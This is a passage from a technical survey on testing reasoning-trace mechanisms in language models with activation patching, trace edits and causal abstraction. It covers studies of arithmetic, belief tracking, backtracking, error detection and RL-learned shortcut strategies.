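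Some models avoid the problem because they use a fixed number of reasoning steps. The model in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) always takes six reasoning steps in vector form, so the third step of one run can be paired with the third step of any other. *SCIT* handles unequal lengths by counting from the end. It swaps only the last k stored steps of the two runs, where k is at most the length of the shorter run. This works if the important content comes at the end, but in Countdown it could pair the second attempt of one run with the fifth attempt of another.

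For the procedure's variables, pairing by event makes more sense, for example by matching the token just before the k-th verdict in each run. Lee and colleagues could do this easily because their Countdown model writes every attempt in the same format. They studied the activations just before "this" or "not", the first word of each verdict. In free text, one trace may contain "no" where another has "that doesn't work", which takes several tokens. Pairing the last token before the verdict avoids having to decide which word of the longer phrase corresponds to "no".

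A candidate such as (3+5)×7 always spans several tokens. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applies distributed alignment search to multi-token phrases by pooling the activations of all their tokens into one representation. Pooling allows phrases of different lengths to be paired, but it discards the position of each piece of information within the phrase.

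The attention cache stores keys and values for each token and layer, and in most current models the keys also encode the token's position. If an experimenter copies the keys from token 20 of the source to token 400 of the base, they will still encode position 20, which places them 380 tokens too far from the tokens that follow. Copying the activations h(t, l) instead avoids this, because the network then computes new keys for the new position.

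### Patching once or at every step

Whether generation uses a store of keys and values (the KV cache) also determines how long a patch lasts. With the cache, a single patch at the comma stays in place for all later tokens, as in the causal model of the whole trace, so it changes the internal verdict for the rest of the run. Some programs instead recompute the whole text for each new token. Unless the experimenter repeats the patch each time, the comma then returns to its original state, and the patch can affect later tokens only through the one token drawn from the patched pass.

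Patching a position after the model has generated later tokens raises the opposite problem. Suppose the model has already written "no; 3×7=21" when the experimenter changes the cached activations at the comma. The cache entries for these later tokens still reflect the original verdict, so the experimenter has to recompute or patch them too. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) describes a patched cache as a context that the model did not compute itself.

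Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B grade-school math problems with two prompts, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and one for the answer alone. They then patched the activations of one token from the reasoning run into the last position of the answer-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer.

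That figure comes from a very large search, in which a trace of 150 tokens, patched at 16 layers, gives 2,400 attempts per problem. Individual patches succeeded much less often, at 33.6% for tokens in the first quarter of Llama's traces and 22.0% for those in the last quarter. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the vectors from successful patches with random ones of the same size, 20.7% of the patches still worked.

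Many patches may also just switch the model from answering immediately to reasoning step by step, after which it solves the problem afresh. Patched runs in which Llama wrote full reasoning were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for those in which it wrote only an answer. Activations from verbs worked better than those from the numbers in a calculation (41.8% against 13.2%). Because the patched activations come from a run on the same question, the experiment cannot distinguish a switch to step-by-step reasoning from a transfer of the solution.

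Patching in activations from a run on a different question tests whether the benefit depends on the solution to the particular problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) included this control in a study of 32 word problems, and patches from the wrong question still helped. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from something else. Neither this study nor the previous one tests whether the model follows a particular algorithm, because neither uses a proposed procedure to predict what each patch should do.

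Repeating a patch at every verdict also changes the prediction. If only the verdict F_1 is changed to "no", the model should reject one candidate and carry on normally, whereas changing every verdict to "no" should make the search endless. Patching at every token also affects forward passes in which the model is not checking anything.

### When sub-answers form

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, investigated when a model computes the values it writes. They used problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?" and gave each model three worked examples, so that it answered in a fixed format:

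A=1+B, B=2+3, B=5, A=1+B, A=1+5, A=6

Because all problems of one type have the same format, every position has an exact counterpart in every other run.

They first trained probes to read the values of A and B from the activations at each position and layer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the problem statement was right 17.9% of the time for A and 50.5% for B. In the trace, the best probes reached at least 97% for both. Each value first became reliably readable in the equation that states it, such as "B=5". The pattern was similar in nine models. It also held for longer problems with three calculations, where the values became readable one after another.

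Kudo and colleagues then swapped activations between runs on different problems, one equation and four layers at a time, for 2,000 problems. They fixed the text to the base run's up to the token of interest and let the model generate only that token. Swapping the trace's "B=2+3" affected the result in "B=5", but swapping the same equation in the problem statement had almost no effect. In general, a swap affected the token of interest only if it was made in the equation containing that token, or in the latest earlier equation that stated information that token depended on.

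Kudo and colleagues conclude that the model computes its answer during the trace instead of fixing it in advance. The swaps give only limited support for this because the text of the trace is forced. When they swap the activations of the problem statement, the trace still contains the original "2+3", so the model can calculate the original result from there. The experiment therefore shows that the problem statement has little direct influence once the trace has repeated it, but it does not measure how the problem statement influences what the model writes.

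The study's score also differs from interchange intervention accuracy because it counts a swap as successful if the model produces the source's value, not the value the procedure predicts after the swap. In one pair, the base is "A=2+B, B=1+3", with the answer 6, and the source is "A=1+B, B=2+4", with the answer 7. If a swap changes only B, from 4 to 6, the procedure predicts 2+6=8, which the study would count as a failure because the source's answer is 7. The two measures agree for the intermediate result B itself. The swaps thus test individual links between steps, and their combined results fit the written procedure, but they do not test it as a whole.

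### Whole algorithms over many tokens

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested a complete high-level model on text spread over many positions. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories, such as one in which Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and asked it what one of the characters believes a container holds.

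Prakash and colleagues' high-level model labels each character, container and drink as "first" or "second", by order of appearance. Each drink also carries the labels of its character and container. When the question is about Carla and her container, the model finds the drink with matching labels and retrieves that drink's own label, "second". It then uses this label to look up the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these two retrievals a lookback, because the network uses attention to look back at an earlier token.

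The test of the last step used a source story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, whose correct answer was its first drink, tea. Activations at the final colon of the prompt were copied from this run into the base run, where the correct answer was coffee. The model should then answer "tea" if the colon's activations already hold the word, or "beer", the base story's first drink, if they hold only the label "first". Copying at layers 34 to 52 gave "beer", and copying after layer 56 gave "tea" in all 80 stories. Because "beer" is correct in neither run, this result is much stronger evidence than a transfer of the source's answer would be.

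The model copies a character's label to both the drink and the end of the question. Swapping the original label changes both copies, so they still match and the answer stays the same. Prakash and colleagues accounted for this in other experiments by holding the activations at the drinks fixed while they swapped those at the characters and containers. When they did this at layers 20 to 34, the model gave the other drink, as predicted.

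They found a similar pattern in stories with a sentence about whether one character can see the other. Swapping the activations of that sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and swapping those of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In between, only swapping both changed the answer. Similarly, a patch at one position of a reasoning trace may have no effect because a second copy of the information is left unchanged. A long trace has many more positions that could hold such copies.

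This study comes closest to a full causal abstraction over many tokens, because it tests the variables of an explicit algorithm one by one. Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model answered correctly, which may have raised the success rates. All the tokens belong to the prompt and the model outputs a short answer, so there is no sampled text that could contradict a patch or change the number of steps.

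In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) compared several algorithms for one task. They trained small language models to read up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and give the resulting order after each one. A sequential algorithm applies the rearrangements one at a time, while an associative algorithm combines neighboring ones into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on.

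To distinguish them, Li and colleagues took two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. They ran the second sequence and restored the activations of the first at one layer, from the beginning up to a chosen position. The result of the first sequence returns only if the restored part includes the position that information about the first rearrangement has reached. For a sequence of eight rearrangements, the algorithms predict the following:

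| Layer | Positions to restore, sequential | Positions to restore, associative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

The number of positions grew exponentially with depth, as the associative algorithm predicts. Some models first computed whether the number of swaps was even or odd, which rules out half the possible orders, and then used a similar method for the rest. The same model could learn either algorithm depending on the order of its training data. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step processing, even though each input was a sequence of steps. They stress that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient for each algorithm. As in the belief study, the models did not generate the sequences themselves.

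### Components of long reasoning traces

Nobody appears to have published a full causal abstraction of a long trace from a model trained by reinforcement learning, or applied distributed alignment search to such a trace. Studies of reasoning models have instead tested single components, such as the check that ends a search.

Lee and colleagues looked for this check in their Countdown model, which they trained from Qwen2.5-3B. They expected it to involve attention heads, the parallel units that move information between positions, because the model has to compare each result with the target in the prompt. When an attempt was correct, 33 of the 576 heads directed at least 10% of their attention to the target. In 300 puzzles that the model normally solved, they switched these heads off each time it was about to write a verdict. The model then rejected nearly all its correct solutions and kept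 searching. Switching off just three heads in one layer had almost the same effect.

The endless search is consistent with the Countdown procedure, but switching heads off tests only whether the verdict can change from "yes" to "no". Lee and colleagues could change the verdict in both directions by adding a vector to the activations, though they give only examples of this. They also found other sets of heads that disable the check, and describe what they found as a critical component, not a full circuit.

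In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, Lee and colleagues needed to switch off 351 of 1,920 heads, and the model usually recovered. For example, it labeled a correct solution as wrong and then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." They take this as a sign of a larger circuit. However, they switched the heads off only at the verdicts, so the same heads were working again when the model wrote "Wait" and may have carried out the second check. Keeping them off for the rest of the trace would help distinguish the two explanations.

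Two other studies examined backtracking, in which a model abandons its current approach and tries another. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, collected traces for 500 tasks from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and had GPT-4o label the passages that backtrack. They then computed a steering vector:

v = average activation in backtracking passages − average activation overall

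The average for backtracking included the token just before each passage, to capture the point where the model changes course. On 50 new tasks, adding v to the activations during generation made three models backtrack more, and subtracting it made them backtrack less. These interventions were at layer 12 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, layer 17 in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and layer 29 in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

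Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found that the vector worked best in the distilled Llama model when they computed it from even earlier activations, 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began. These tokens were usually near the start of the previous sentence. An experimenter who pairs two traces at the word "Wait" could therefore miss part of the cause. Ward and colleagues also computed the vector from the original Llama model's activations on the same traces. The original model had no reasoning training, but its vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the original model backtrack.

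The vector explains only part of the model's backtracking. Ward and colleagues found it in the activations at many points where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. The two-variable time series showed a similar gap between observation and intervention. Ward and colleagues suggest that several such directions may together trigger backtracking.

The measure of backtracking was the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm", and random noise in the activations also raised the frequency of "wait". In the Countdown procedure, a failed check must also lead the model to drop candidate C_k and propose C_{k+1}. To test whether the vector sets F_k, an experimenter could add it just before the verdict on a correct candidate. If the vector sets F_k and the model follows the procedure, the model should write "no" and move on to a new candidate. If the model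 instead writes "wait" and then confirms the same solution, this would count as backtracking by the word measure but as a failure under causal abstraction.

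## Interventions that change the mechanism under study

Changing a number in a trace usually also introduces an error, as Tan's edits did. If the model reacts to the error, the experiment measures that reaction as well as the number's normal role. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that testing a reasoning step can change what the step does.

### Editing a worked addition

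Kang and colleagues studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds two three-digit numbers. They chose this task because the model may be able to solve it without writing any steps, which leaves open whether the written steps matter. The model's own traces varied slightly in format, so they generated 256 traces from one template, differing only in the numbers. For 111 + 435, the trace splits the second number into 400, 30 and 5 and adds them one at a time: 111+400=511, 511+30=541, 541+5=546. It then states the sum twice more before the model answers.

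The first experiment changed one number in the text and recorded the next number the model produced. For example, if the second sum begins with 611 instead of 511, a model following the written procedure would produce 641. The model gave the number expected from the procedure 39.3% of the time, averaged over five steps. Even when the model only had to copy the final sum, it copied the edited one about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

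The number 511 appears twice, as the result of the first sum and at the start of the second. Editing one or both copies had very different effects on the result of the second sum:

| Edited text | Result follows the edit |
|---|---|
| first 511 only | 9.4% |
| second 511 only | 21.1% |
| both | 100% |

With both copies edited, the trace contained the false equation 111+400=611, yet the model added 30 to 611 every time. Similarly, changing only the last written statement of the sum never changed the final answer, while changing the last two did so in 99.2% of cases.

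When the copies of 511 disagree, the model must usually get its result from somewhere else. Kang and colleagues think it computes the intermediate sum from the original numbers in the problem. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) makes this plausible by showing that, in three-digit addition, simple probes could recover the correct answer from a model's activations even when its output was wrong.

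For the second experiment, Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after each edit. They labeled 60 continuations by hand and had a language model label all 3,072:

| What the model does after the edit | By hand | By language model |
|---|---|---|
| openly corrects the error | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| carries the error through to the answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| adds an unusual step that leads back to the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
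| reasons with the error, then states the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

The hand-labeled sample covers only five additions, so the larger set probably gives better estimates of the rates. Kang and colleagues treat the last two responses as justifications of an answer the model already had. They find open corrections harder to interpret. The model may have checked the sum in front of it, or noticed that the sum would not lead to an answer it had already computed.

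### Patching layers and fixing attention

The other two experiments focus on the second sum, where edits to the text succeeded only 21.1% of the time. In the third experiment, Kang and colleagues replaced the activations at the second 511 instead of editing the text. The new activations came from a problem with a different hundreds digit, such as 111 + 535, where 611 is the correct intermediate sum. Patches at layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the predicted result, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original result unchanged.

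Kang and colleagues infer that the model evaluates the number in the first few layers. A patch after those layers overwrites any sign of a problem, while a patch in the last layers comes too late to affect the result. Patching every layer up to a given one produced a similar pattern, which suggests that the sign of a problem is stored at the edited token.

The fourth experiment concerns attention patterns, which specify how strongly each position draws on each earlier one. Kang and colleagues recorded these patterns on 20 other additions without edits, then imposed them on the 256 traces with an edited number. The model gave the predicted result 73.3% of the time. As a control, they imposed patterns from edited runs of the same 20 additions, and the rate was 14.7%, so replacing the attention patterns is not enough by itself to make the model follow the edit.

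### The argument, premise by premise

Kang and colleagues conclude that a failed edit does not show that a step is idle in ordinary runs. Their argument depends on three premises:

1. The model detects many of the edits.
2. After detecting an edit, it relies less on the edited number.
3. Without an edit, it relies on the written number.

The explicit corrections are good evidence for the first premise. The 100% result, in which the model always follows a false equation, seems to conflict with this premise but may be compatible with it. There, the experimenters supply the text up to the end of the second sum, past the point where the model might have written "wait". The model may detect the false equation at that point but not use this information later.

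The attention experiment and the edits to single copies both support the second premise. The third is harder to establish. In an unedited trace, both copies of 511 and the original problem all lead to 541, so the result is overdetermined, meaning that each of these causes might be enough to produce it. Kang and colleagues infer the ordinary mechanism from runs with imposed attention. The edits to both copies may be better evidence, because they don't tamper with the network's activations and the written number fully determines the result.

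Kang and colleagues also found that the model often gave substantial probability to both the original and the predicted number, so it seems to combine several sources of information. They suggest that an edit makes a written step matter less, without turning a genuine step into a mere justification.

How far the result generalizes is uncertain. A few other steps showed a similar but mostly weaker dependence on the patched layer, and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model followed edits much more often. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted single steps in three model families and found that the models tended to ignore the errors on easy tasks and follow them on hard ones. The problem may therefore be unusually severe for addition. Kang and colleagues expect the problem to persist on harder tasks because each step is still easy.

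### Error detection as part of the algorithm

A defender of causal abstraction could reply that the edits refute only a procedure with no step for checking earlier work. Editing the text does not change the network's weights, and may only activate a different branch of a fixed rule.

To make the reply concrete, let W₁ and W₂ be the two copies of 511, and let D be "yes" if they differ and "no" otherwise. If D is "no", the model adds 30 to W₂. If D is "yes", it uses the result implied by the original problem. We can compare this procedure with one that always adds 30 to W₂:

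| Intervention | Without D | With D | Observed share of 641 or its equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| edit W₁ to 611 | 541 | 541 | 9.4% |
| edit W₂ to 611 | 641 | 541 | 21.1% |
| edit both to 611 | 641 | 641 | 100% |
| patch W₂ at layers 5 to 19 | 641 | 641 | most |
| edit W₂ and impose unedited attention | 641 | 641 | 73.3% |

The patch comes from a run in which both copies agreed, so it can set D to "no" as well as W₂ to 611. Imposing attention from unedited runs may prevent D from affecting the result. The two procedures differ only when the experimenter edits W₂ alone, and in that case the procedure with D does much better.

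This reply is an argument, not an experimental finding. The table uses results that were already known when we defined D, and a procedure with enough extra variables can fit almost anything. A decisive experiment would swap D alone. The experimenter could look for a subspace that carries D in one set of additions, then test it on others:

- With both copies edited to 611, swap in D from a run where the copies disagree. The result should change from 641 to 541.
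- With only W₂ edited, swap in D from an unedited run. The result should change from 541 to 641.
- In an unedited trace, swap in either value of D. The result should stay at 541.

If all three predictions hold, the simpler procedure was wrong and the method can describe the reaction to errors. If no such subspace exists, or the swaps only disrupt the arithmetic, D is not a good description of what the network does. That result would strengthen Kang and colleagues' case for extending causal abstraction to include the effects of the measurement itself.

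Kang and colleagues tried something close to the second swap. They used Venhoff and colleagues' method to make a vector that promotes backtracking, then subtracted it from the activations at the edited number. The share of predicted results rose from 21.1% to 56.6%. Adding the vector lowered the share, and random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between edited and unedited activations was almost unrelated to this vector, so the network may not normally mark errors this way. Kang and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

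### Evidence that models check for errors

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) reports a mechanism that resembles D. Four small language models judged whether solutions to simple word problems were valid. Some attention heads responded to whether the calculated result matched the final answer. If a solution said that 5 + 8 = 16 and then gave 16 as the answer, the models usually missed the error. Qwen-2.5-1.5B was right in only about 12% of such cases, although it could compute the correct sum itself.

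Bertolazzi and colleagues then replaced the activations of six of these heads with activations from a solution whose two numbers disagreed. This greatly improved detection of consistent errors, while patching six random heads did not. Experimenters can therefore manipulate error detection as a variable, at least when a model's task is to judge a solution. The experiment does not show that the same heads control what a model writes next in its own reasoning.

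In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error into the traces of reasoning models and had the models continue. On grade-school problems, distilled DeepSeek-R1 models left the error uncorrected in the trace but still answered correctly in 55% to 78% of cases. Without an inserted error, they produced a wrong trace but a right answer in at most 1.9% of runs.

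The percentages in that comparison have different bases, so they don't establish that the mechanism appears only under intervention. Most unedited traces were correct and left nothing to recover from. Among the unedited runs with a wrong trace, the four models tested recovered in about 5% to 11% of cases. A large gap remains, but natural errors also tend to occur on problems the model finds hard, while the experimenters inserted errors into easy problems too. A fairer comparison would match natural and inserted errors on the same problems.

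Phan and colleagues also computed a vector from the difference between runs that recovered and ordinary runs. Adding it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. This shows that the vector affects recovery, but not that it carries a variable with the values "error" and "no error".

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, their probes often predicted from the activations whether a trace would end in a wrong answer, but four attempts to use this signal to improve reasoning largely failed. When they blended activations from correct traces into new runs, one model's accuracy fell from 65% to 0%. They conclude that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but does not control it.

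This is a reason not to treat every readable error signal as a causal variable, but it does not rule out D as one, because the probes predicted whether the whole trace would fail, whereas D records a mismatch between two particular numbers. Improving an answer also requires something different from changing a verdict, since a model may detect that its reasoning is wrong without having a better answer.

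### Does fixed attention show the ordinary mechanism?

Imposing attention patterns from unedited runs shows what the model would produce if the edited number could affect the information passed between positions but not which positions attend to which. This helps separate the two effects. But combining an edited number with attention from a different problem puts the network in a state it would not ordinarily be in.

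Kang and colleagues report signs of damage at other steps. When they imposed attention from edited runs at the first sum, the model often produced seemingly random numbers close to the original or predicted result. At the first restatement of the final sum, the model followed the edit less often with either kind of attention imposed than when its attention could change. They suggest that the imposed patterns generally damage the computation, and that the original answer prevails at this restatement because more parts of the network support it.

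A simple check is to impose the same patterns on unedited traces. Any drop in accuracy would measure the damage the replacement does on its own. The experimenter could also edit both copies of 511 and impose attention from runs where the two copies don't match. If those patterns produce the reaction to an error, the model should follow the edits much less often than the usual 100% of the time.

### Compensation after damage

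Switching off part of a network causes a related problem. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer during factual recall made another layer's effect increase, which partly compensated for the loss. Judging the missing layer by the small change in output would therefore underestimate its importance. The paper recommends measuring how later components change as well as the total effect on the output.

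*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation for individual attention heads across general pretraining text, although it was incomplete and noisy. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces apparent self-repair to components that already oppose one another in the intact model, so compensation need not involve a backup that starts working only after the damage. If the same is true of GPT-OSS-20B, an edit may just shift the balance between sources of information that were already active.

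Compensation is especially likely in reasoning traces because they repeat so much information. Experimenters can edit all the copies together, as Kang and colleagues did with 511, or hold some copies fixed while changing others, as Prakash and colleagues did in their belief experiments.

### Dormant pathways and unnatural activations

An intervention can also make an unimportant part of the network look important. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when an experimenter patches a single direction in the activations. Suppose a layer has two activations, x and y. The input determines x, but nothing later uses it. The output depends on y, but y is 0 for both inputs:

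| Run | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| base | −1 | 0 |
| source | 1 | 0 |
| base after patching the diagonal direction | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal direction is (1, 1)/√2. To patch it, the experimenter replaces the base's component along this direction with the source's and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. This changes the base activation from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output changes because y is now 1, a value it had in neither run. The patch activates a dormant pathway, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the layer normally passes on the information in x.

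Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a task where a model must complete a sentence with the correct name. Patching it seemed to change the model's information about a name's position, although earlier work had found that the layer containing the direction contributed very little to the task. They recommend supporting a successful patch with other evidence about the mechanism. They also find the problem less likely in the residual stream, the activations that pass from layer to layer, than inside a layer's feed-forward component.

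It also helps to patch the whole activation vector. In the example, that gives (1, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. *Whose Effect Is It?* proves that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole if the network responds approximately linearly. Here, patching the diagonal changes y by 1 and patching the perpendicular direction changes it by −1, so the total is 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole when the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

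The same study found that distributed alignment search often selects such parts because its usual training objective rewards larger effects. Training it to match the effect of a full input swap removed most of the excess just before the output. Experimenters who search for D should therefore report the effect of patching the whole state as well as the effect of patching only the learned subspace.

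*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that several common interventions produce activations outside the network's usual range. This is harmless for many purposes if the difference does not affect later layers. But these activations can turn on units that are inactive on all normal inputs, or change behavior only in contexts the experimenter did not test. Resampling the model's own text, as Macar and colleagues do, avoids some unnatural inputs but rarely produces the wrong sum required for a test.

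The study's proposed remedy adds a penalty when learning the alignment. For each swap, the experimenter averages natural activations that have the high-level values the swap should produce, then penalizes any difference between this average and the patched activations. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to their usual distribution without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. A modified version also helped alignments transfer to new cases in small synthetic networks. But the penalty does not distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones, and a smaller difference can still activate a hidden pathway.

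For the addition traces, the remedy also depends on the choice of high-level variables. Natural runs contain many examples of 611 where both copies agree, which can supply a target for "W₂ = 611, D = no", but few, if any, where the model has written 511 and then copied it as 611. Without the variable D, the experimenter could average only the consistent examples and use them as the target for every 611, which would train the patch to remove the sign of an error that the edit produces.

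## Models of strategies learned through reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues studied addition traces that followed a template, which fixed the order of the steps in advance. Reinforcement learning normally leaves that order to the language model. A high-level model of a learned strategy must therefore represent how the language model selects each step, as well as what the step computes.

### From one trace to a policy

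Such a high-level model needs a state S_k, which records everything that can affect the next move, a rule that picks the move, and a rule for stopping:

- M_k = Pick(S_k, N_k), where M_k is the k-th move and N_k is the noise behind the choice
- S_{k+1} = Update(S_k, M_k)
- the search ends if Stop(S_{k+1}) is "yes"

In Countdown, the state consists of the numbers, the target and the attempts so far. Pick proposes a candidate, Update adds the candidate and its value to the state, and Stop compares the value with the target. These rules form a policy that determines the next move in every state, including the many that a given trace never reaches.

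A single trace is consistent with many policies. In the running example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 26, the model tried (3+5)×7=56 and then 3×7+5=26. It may have been following the rule "after a failure, start with a different operation" or the rule "after a result that is too high, aim lower". To test which, an experimenter can begin the trace with "5×7−3=32, no". The first rule then permits (3+7)×5=50 but not 3×7+5=26, because both 5×7−3 and 3×7+5 start with a multiplication. The second rule permits the reverse. The model's choice also depends on noise, so the experimenter needs many continuations from each of many such beginnings.

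Every training update changes the network's weights and may change the policy. A claim about a strategy therefore applies to one checkpoint, a saved version of the network from a particular point in training.

### A grammar in which every step can be checked

In most tasks, researchers cannot tell whether a strategy that appears during training is new, because they don't know what the original model had learned. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar. The grammar has 20 letters, and each letter has one to three possible expansions, which are strings of two to six letters. No two expansions are the same, so a string such as "ae" can contract back into only one letter.

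The network first learned from random chains of expansions and contractions, each of which applied one rule. Abdulsalam and colleagues then gave it long words made by repeatedly expanding a single letter. It had to contract each word back to that letter in at most 256 tokens, writing out every step. They trained it with the same kind of group-based reinforcement learning that DeepSeek-AI used, with four traces per group. A trace earned a reward of 1 if it had the right format and ended in the right letter. The reward did not depend on whether the steps obeyed the grammar, so the network could have learned to reach the right letter through invalid steps.

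Since the rules are known, a program can sort every contraction into one of four kinds. In these examples, the arrow shows the direction of the contraction, and the grammar permits ae→c, bc→a and dff→b:

| Kind of step | Example | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| primitive | ae→c | applies one rule |
| macro | bae→a | combines ae→c and then bc→a |
| parallel | dffae→bc | applies dff→b and ae→c at once |
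| spurious | dae→a | no combination of rules allows it |

At difficulty level 1, a solution made of primitive steps fits within 256 tokens. Each higher level needs one more primitive step than the level before, so the network must find a shorter route. Before reinforcement learning, it rarely solved these problems, even when Abdulsalam and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any one of 1,024 samples was correct:

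| Level | Solved with 64 samples | 256 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 6.25% | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| 3 | 0% | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| all | 11.25% | 13.75% | 17.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the network could solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 samples, although it had trained only on levels 1 to 3. Early in training, its successful traces consisted mainly of primitive steps. Macro steps began to increase around iteration 5,000 and overtook primitive steps near iteration 12,500. Parallel steps became common later. By the end, most macro steps reused combinations that the network had written at earlier checkpoints.

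Abdulsalam and colleagues compared this with rejection fine-tuning, which keeps only the correct traces and trains the network to imitate them. It improved the network faster at first but then levelled off, and it produced many more spurious steps. They explain the difference by looking at how training treats a feature of a trace, such as a particular spurious step. Suppose n of the G traces for a problem are correct, and the feature appears in k⁺ correct traces and k⁻ wrong ones. Leaving aside details such as the limit on the size of each update, the pressure on the feature is proportional to:

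k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If two of four traces are correct, and a spurious step appears in one correct trace and both wrong ones, the pressure on that step is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5. The step therefore becomes less common. Rejection fine-tuning instead discards the wrong traces and trains the network to imitate the step in the correct trace that contains it.

### When two steps become one

Early in training, a suitable high-level model for the word "bae" has three states: bae, bc and a. By the end, the network may write bae→a directly, and the model that matches the text has only two states, bae and a. This shorter model is the longer one with bc marginalized out and, as with merging variables over time, it fits more mechanisms than the longer one does.

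An experimenter who uses the same alignment throughout training could misinterpret this change. At an early checkpoint, "the word after the first step" is bc, and replacing it with another word should change the result, but at a late checkpoint that word is the result itself. Interchange intervention accuracy for the three-state model would therefore fall even if the network still performed the same two contractions without writing the first one down.

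Near iteration 12,500, when the two kinds of step were equally common, neither model would cover all of the network's traces. A better high-level model would choose between a primitive step and a macro step at each state, and the interesting change during training would be in how Pick makes that choice.

### Does the network still compute the skipped step?

The audit by Abdulsalam and colleagues shows that bae→a is a valid step, but not how the network computes it. The network might contract "ae" to c in its activations and then combine b and c. Or it might have learned to map "bae" directly to a without representing c. Both mechanisms produce the same text, so both pass the audit, and only an intervention on the activations can distinguish them.

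Nobody appears to have run this experiment, but it would be easy to design with this grammar. Suppose the grammar also includes the contractions gh→f, bf→d and kf→m. The base run is bae→a, which skips the word bc, and the source run is kgh→m, which skips kf. The experimenter copies the activations that may hold the skipped letter f from the source run to the base run. In this task the network writes which contraction it is using before it writes the new word, so the copying must happen before then. If the activations do hold the skipped letter, the base run now combines b with f and gives d, which neither original run produces.

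The activations might instead hold the letters g and h, not yet contracted. A network that has learned the macro step bgh→d would then also give d. To rule this out, the experimenter should choose letters for which the network, when it reads "bgh" in the text, still takes the primitive step to bf. The possible results are then all different:

| What the swapped activations carry | What the base run gives |
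|---|---|
| the skipped letter, f | d |
| the letters g and h | bf |
| the whole result, m | m |
| nothing that later layers use | a |

If the network still computes the skipped word, swaps at some middle layers should give d, and swaps at later layers should give m, because the activations there already hold the result. If it maps "bae" directly to a, no layer should give d. Failing to find d would be weaker evidence than finding it, because the network could store the letter at a position the experimenter did not try, or at several positions at once. Repeating the test at several checkpoints would show whether the network first stops writing out the intermediate step and later stops computing it.

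In a second experiment, which hints at the answer, Abdulsalam and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits within 128 tokens. They gave the operations meaningless names, taught the model to remove one operation at a time, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fit the limit, but rarely solved longer ones even with 1,024 samples. Afterwards, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels with 16 samples. Each of these solutions contained at least one valid macro step.

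The variable names changed from problem to problem, so the model could not have memorized whole strings. Abdulsalam and colleagues counted how often it applied each type of shortcut correctly:

| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| A XOR (B XOR B) → A | yes | 20 of 20 |
| A AND (B XOR NOT B) → A | yes | 22 of 22 |
| A OR (B XOR B) → A | no | 7 of 9 |
| (A AND B) OR A → A | no | 0 of 11 |

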